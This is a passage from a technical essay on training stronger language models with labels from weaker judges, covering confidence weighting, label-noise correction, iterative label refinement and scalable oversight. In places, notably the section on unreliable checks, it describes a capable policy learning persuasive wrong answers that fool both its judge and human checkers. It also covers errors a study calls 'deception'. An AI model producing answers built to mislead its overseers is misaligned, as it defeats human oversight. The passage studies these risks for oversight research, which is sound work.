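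That general limit applies to one part of training. Frankel and colleagues showed that the variance of residual correction has the same kind of floor. Whether a policy can still learn well from a weak judge is an empirical question.

### Stronger policies trained by weaker judges

The best-known early evidence comes from Burns and colleagues, who in 2023 trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, credit them with showing that the stronger model can outperform the one that labelled its data, which is called weak-to-strong generalisation. The usual measure is how much of the gap between the weak model's score and the strong model's score with correct labels is recovered by training the strong model on weak labels. If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model scores 80% with correct labels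 and 70% with weak ones, it has recovered half the gap. In reward modelling, Burns and colleagues found a noticeable gap between training on weak labels and training on human ones. But in the HelpSteer3 test by Le and colleagues, the 8B model trained on the 1.7B judge's labels was less accurate than the judge.

In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2025) tested policies that write responses. They split about 100,000 of Anthropic's dialogue comparisons in half and trained OPT-125M, a very small model, on the human labels in one half. This model then labeled the other half, and they used DPO to train much larger policies on its labels. For comparison, they trained the same policies on the original human labels for that half. A large reward model scored the policies' responses.

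The judge's labels gave slightly higher average scores for all three policies: 4.84 against 4.63 for a 1.3B policy, 6.91 against 6.69 for a 13B policy, and 7.90 against 7.19 for Mistral-7B. The judge's size made little difference. For the 1.3B policy, the scores were 4.78 with a 1.3B judge, 4.91 with an 8B judge, and 4.52 with GPT-4, which was only prompted, not trained on the human labels.

These results are weak evidence that a tiny judge needs no correction. The judge agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs, and one of Tao and Li's tests casts doubt on how much the labels mattered. They trained a policy only on the pairs where the judge disagreed with the human label, so every label was the reverse of the human one. The policy's score still rose by 1.79 over the untrained model, about 70% of the gain from the full set. Before DPO, each policy had learned to imitate the responses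 labelled as better, so much of the gain may come from practice at writing dialogue. The reward model also scored the human's choice higher in 56% of the disagreements, yet it gave a lower score to the policy trained on human labels. The small judge's labels may follow a more consistent pattern that is easier to learn.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, extended this method by giving more weight to labels the judge is confident about. The weight on each pair's loss is

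weight = 2 × (judge's probability that the response it chose is better) − 1

A label with 90% confidence gets a weight of 0.8, and one with 60% confidence gets 0.2. If the judge's probabilities are accurate, the weight equals 1 − 2ε, where ε is the probability that the pair's label is wrong. Confidence weighting multiplies the pair's loss by this factor, so doubtful pairs have less influence, whereas the rDPO loss divides by it. Confidence weighting reduces noise but doesn't correct bias. If the judge is confidently wrong about long responses, those mistakes will get a high weight.

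The table shows results for Qwen policies on the dialogue data. The judge was Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on 30% of the human labels. Each figure is the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the trained policy's response higher than its starting model's.

| Policy size | Human labels | Tao and Li's method | Confidence weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 53.4% | 55.8% | 63.3% |
| 3B | 66.0% | 63.3% | 73.3% |
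| 7B | 71.1% | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| 14B | 78.8% | 81.4% | 80.6% |

Confidence weighting beat human labels at every size, but its lead fell from 9.9 points to 1.8 as the policy grew. The same happened with Qwen on summaries. The lead did not decline steadily with OPT policies, and each result comes from a single training run, so it isn't clear that the advantage disappears when the policy is much more capable than the judge. It would be worth repeating the comparison with larger models.

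The last two columns differ in how the judge was trained as well as in the weights. Afzali and colleagues trained their judge as a reward model, and it matched 63.2% of the human labels. The same small model matched only 52.6% when they trained it in Tao and Li's way. A fairer test of the weighting kept the better judge and let the weights vary only between 0.5 and 1. The average result on three sets of dialogue data fell from 72.7% to 69.4%, so the weighting itself probably helps.

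The 52.6% is also troubling because a judge barely better than a coin toss produced labels that trained the 14B policy at least as well as human labels did. Either the policy needed very little from the labels, or the evaluation doesn't detect differences in label quality. The comparison may also be uneven. Each starting model had been trained to imitate the responses its set of labels favoured, so a policy trained on worse labels may have had a weaker starting model to beat.

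Unlike the DDPO tests, Afzali and colleagues' experiments included policies trained with DPO on the human-labelled part alone. Confidence weighting beat these policies at every split they tried. With 20% of the human labels, it scored 70.3%, against 69.7% for DPO on all of them. So a weak judge seems able to extend human preferences to new pairs, but 20% of this dataset is about 34,000 labels, far more than 500.

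Both studies used human labels to train the judge, but not to correct it afterwards. They also compared the policy with one trained on human labels, so they don't show directly whether the policy surpassed the judge at telling good responses from bad. DDPO corrected a weak judge, but that judge was slightly larger than the policy. These experiments therefore don't show whether correction helps when the policy is much more capable than the judge.

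### Confident mistakes where the judge is unsure

An average score can also hide which examples a policy gets wrong. Osooli and colleagues looked for cases where the strong model was confidently wrong and the weak model that labelled its training data was unsure. They trained the weak model on human labels for a third of each dataset, trained the strong model on the weak model's labels for another third, and kept the last third, with its human labels, for testing. They called the strong model confidently wrong if it gave the correct response less than 25% probability, and the weak model unsure if it gave that response between 25% and 75%.

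The share of the strong model's errors that fit this description ranged from 0.2% to 45.7%, depending on the dataset and how the two models were trained. The 45.7% came from a safety dataset, with reinforcement learning for both models. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the same procedure gave 7.3%, and the highest share there, 16.2%, came from using a weak model trained by imitation instead. So the weak model's training affected where the strong model went wrong.

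Osooli and colleagues suggest using the spread of the strong model's confidence as a warning sign, because it had a rank correlation of 0.93 with these errors. They calculated the correlation from eight combinations of dataset and training method, all with Llama models, and call it exploratory. Part of the correlation also follows from how the errors are defined, since a model whose confidence stays near 50% can't be confidently wrong. They call the errors "deception", but the measure uses only probabilities and doesn't show intent to mislead.

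A developer who can check some labels can find these errors more easily than the ones on which the judge and the policy agree. Pairs on which the judge is unsure and the policy is confident are good candidates for targeted checks. Confidence weighting alone would help little with these pairs, because it gives them a weight of at most 0.5, so the policy learns little from them where guidance is most needed.

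### When people can check only the easy answers

Suppose people can check only the easier half of the pool of 100,000 pairs. The judge is wrong on 10% of these and 38% of the harder half, or 24% overall. The 500 checks therefore give a flip rate of 10%, plus or minus 2.6 points, which is accurate for the easier half but too low for the whole pool. If developers use 10% in rDPO for every pair, the hard pairs' labels keep only 30% of their intended strength. Residual correction does no better, because it removes the bias found on the easier pairs, and the checks don't measure the bias on the harder ones.

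Reweighting can't help, because the hard pairs had no chance of selection. Without further assumptions, the flip rate on the hard half could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate could be from 5% to 55%. Checking more easy pairs wouldn't narrow that range.

Developers can narrow it only by assuming something about how errors grow with difficulty. Suppose they sort the checkable pairs by difficulty into three equal groups and find flip rates of 5%, 10% and 15%. Extending that trend to three harder groups gives 20%, 25% and 30%, an average of 25% for the hard half. The method would even pass a test that predicted the third group's rate from the first two. But the 25% estimate would still be well below the true 38%, because a judge's accuracy may drop sharply once the answers are too difficult for it to assess.

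"Can't check" may only mean "can't check in five minutes." An expert with an hour and the right tools could settle many pairs that a crowd worker can't. Fifty such checks on random hard pairs would put their flip rate at 38%, plus or minus 13 points. That estimate is crude, but it is enough to show that the 10% figure doesn't apply to these pairs.

The checks on easy pairs may still help, because a policy that learns from them to prefer correct answers to padded ones may carry that preference over to hard questions. The correction formulas don't capture this effect. Researchers hope for the same kind of transfer in weak-to-strong generalisation, and developers would need some hard questions with known answers to test for it.

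### When people cannot check reliably

Every correction treats the human label as right. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of a set of difficult pairs and people are right on only 55%. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on 47% of pairs, and a developer who trusts the human labels would conclude that the judge is barely better than chance. Residual correction would then pull the policy away from the judge's labels and towards the less accurate human ones.

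If the developer knows that people are wrong 45% of the time, the earlier formula recovers the judge's true flip rate of 20%. But the formula divides by 1 − 2 × 0.45, or 0.1, so with 500 checks the margin of error is plus or minus 44 points. Reducing it to 3.7 points would take about 70,000 checks. The estimate is also very sensitive to the assumed human error rate, rising from 20% to 25% if the developer assumes 44% instead of 45%.

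Mistakes that the judge and the human checkers share are worse, because no number of checks will reveal them. Once people's labels guide the training, it favors answers that people overrate as well as ones the judge overrates. A capable policy could learn to write wrong answers that convince both. Suppose that in a set of pairs, each with a correct answer and a persuasive wrong one, the judge and the checkers both choose the wrong one 70% of the time, on the same pairs. Because they never disagree, the measured flip rate is zero and residual correction changes nothing. Fresh checks in every round would not help, since the new answers would also persuade the people checking them.

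Human labels can be poor even where quality matters most to the developer. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) cites a 2024 finding that some ChatGPT training data rated "flawless" contained flaws.

### Refining demonstrations instead

Ye and colleagues studied what happens when all the supervision is unreliable. They tested tasks with verifiable answers, such as school mathematics and database queries, as well as safe instruction-following. A small model, standing in for fallible people, wrote example answers (demonstrations). They trained a larger policy to imitate these, then ran several rounds of DPO on comparisons made by a classifier built from the same small model. The models ranged from Gemma 2B to Llama 3 70B.

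After imitation, the larger policy was more accurate on every task than the small model whose demonstrations it had copied, but well below the same policy trained on correct demonstrations. DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the policy worse. On the mathematics task, DPO did improve the policy from the same flawed start when a perfect evaluator made the comparisons, so the unreliable comparisons were the main problem.

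Ye and colleagues trace the failure to the penalty, of strength β, that keeps the policy near its starting point. A weak penalty gave the best results when the comparisons were reliable. When they were unreliable, it led to over-optimization, so only a strong penalty gave any improvement. But a policy that has learned mistakes from its demonstrations has to change a lot to unlearn them, and a strong penalty prevents that.

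Their alternative, iterative label refinement (ILR), uses the comparisons to improve the demonstrations. The policy writes a second version of each demonstration, and the unreliable evaluator picks the one it judges better, which stays in the dataset. A new policy then learns to imitate the updated demonstrations, and the process repeats.

This method tolerates bad comparisons. Suppose 60% of the demonstrations are correct, 70% of the policy's alternatives are correct, and the errors are independent. In 42% of cases both are correct, so the choice doesn't matter. In 46% exactly one is correct. If the evaluator picks the correct one in 65% of those cases, 72% of the updated demonstrations will be correct. Even choosing at random would raise the share from 60% to 65%, because the policy's answers are better on average. A wrong choice affects one demonstration, whereas in DPO a wrong label can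 keep widening a score gap throughout training.

ILR improved the policy more than DPO did on mathematics, code and safe instruction-following. Ye and colleagues then replaced the small model with people working under time limits, who wrote and compared answers to general instructions for Llama 3 70B. ILR again improved on the first policy and beat DPO. Time limits only roughly imitate the difficulty of supervising a more capable system, because a hurried person makes mistakes that a careful second look would catch, while an expert facing a superior system may stay wrong however long they look.

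The standard of comparison probably explains much of the difference between this result and Tao and Li's finding that policies trained with DPO did as well on a tiny judge's labels as on human ones. Tao and Li compared a weak judge with crowd workers, who were often wrong themselves, and used a reward model to score the results. Ye and colleagues compared weak supervision with the truth on mathematics and code, which makes their test more relevant to tasks with right answers. Their results support the hope that strong policies can surpass the models that teach them, but preference training on uncorrected weak comparisons isn't a dependable way to achieve this.

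ILR doesn't need a human-checked set, but it would benefit from one where people can judge some of the answers. If people checked 500 random replacements, the developers could estimate how often the new demonstration was really better, and could stop replacing demonstrations when the new ones were no longer better.

### Helping the checkers

The other approach is to make people's labels more reliable. Ye and colleagues describe this as the main focus of research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that are hard for people. In one version, an AI model writes a critique of each answer, and a person decides whether it is right. It is much easier to check a claim that line 40 of a program fails on an empty list than to find the fault without help.

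Even modest help for the checkers would make the estimate of the judge's flip rate much more precise. If critiques raised the checkers' accuracy from 55% to 75%, the divisor in the formula for the flip rate would rise from 0.1 to 0.5. With 500 checks, the margin of error would fall from 44 points to about 9. Without the critiques, the same reduction would take about 25 times as many checks. In the Skywork experiments, human checks helped far more when people had guidelines and tools, which suggests that assistance matters in practice.

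Human checkers who rely on a model's critiques may adopt its errors. If the same model writes the critiques and judges the pairs, it will probably miss the same faults in both roles, and checkers who rely on it will agree with the judge more often, whether or not the judge is right. The disagreement rate would then fall, and the developer could mistake that for an improvement in the judge. Using an unrelated model as the critic reduces this risk. Developers can also measure the risk by mixing in pairs with known answers, including some with persuasive wrong responses, and comparing the checkers' accuracy with and without critiques.

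Some biases can be measured even when nobody can tell which answer is right. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons alone can't separate an answer's quality from the judge's preference in presentation, because the two have the same effect on the labels. One remedy it gives is to show the judge a short and a long version of the same solution. If the judge consistently prefers the long one, the content can't be the reason. People need only confirm that the two versions say the same thing, which is much easier than confirming that the solution is correct. In the paper's tests of fifteen judges, cheap models strongly preferred wordy answers, while frontier models showed no such preference. A judge that is much weaker than the policy is therefore more likely to need this test. The test can't find errors of substance, however, so a judge that passes it may still prefer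 a wrong proof to a right one.
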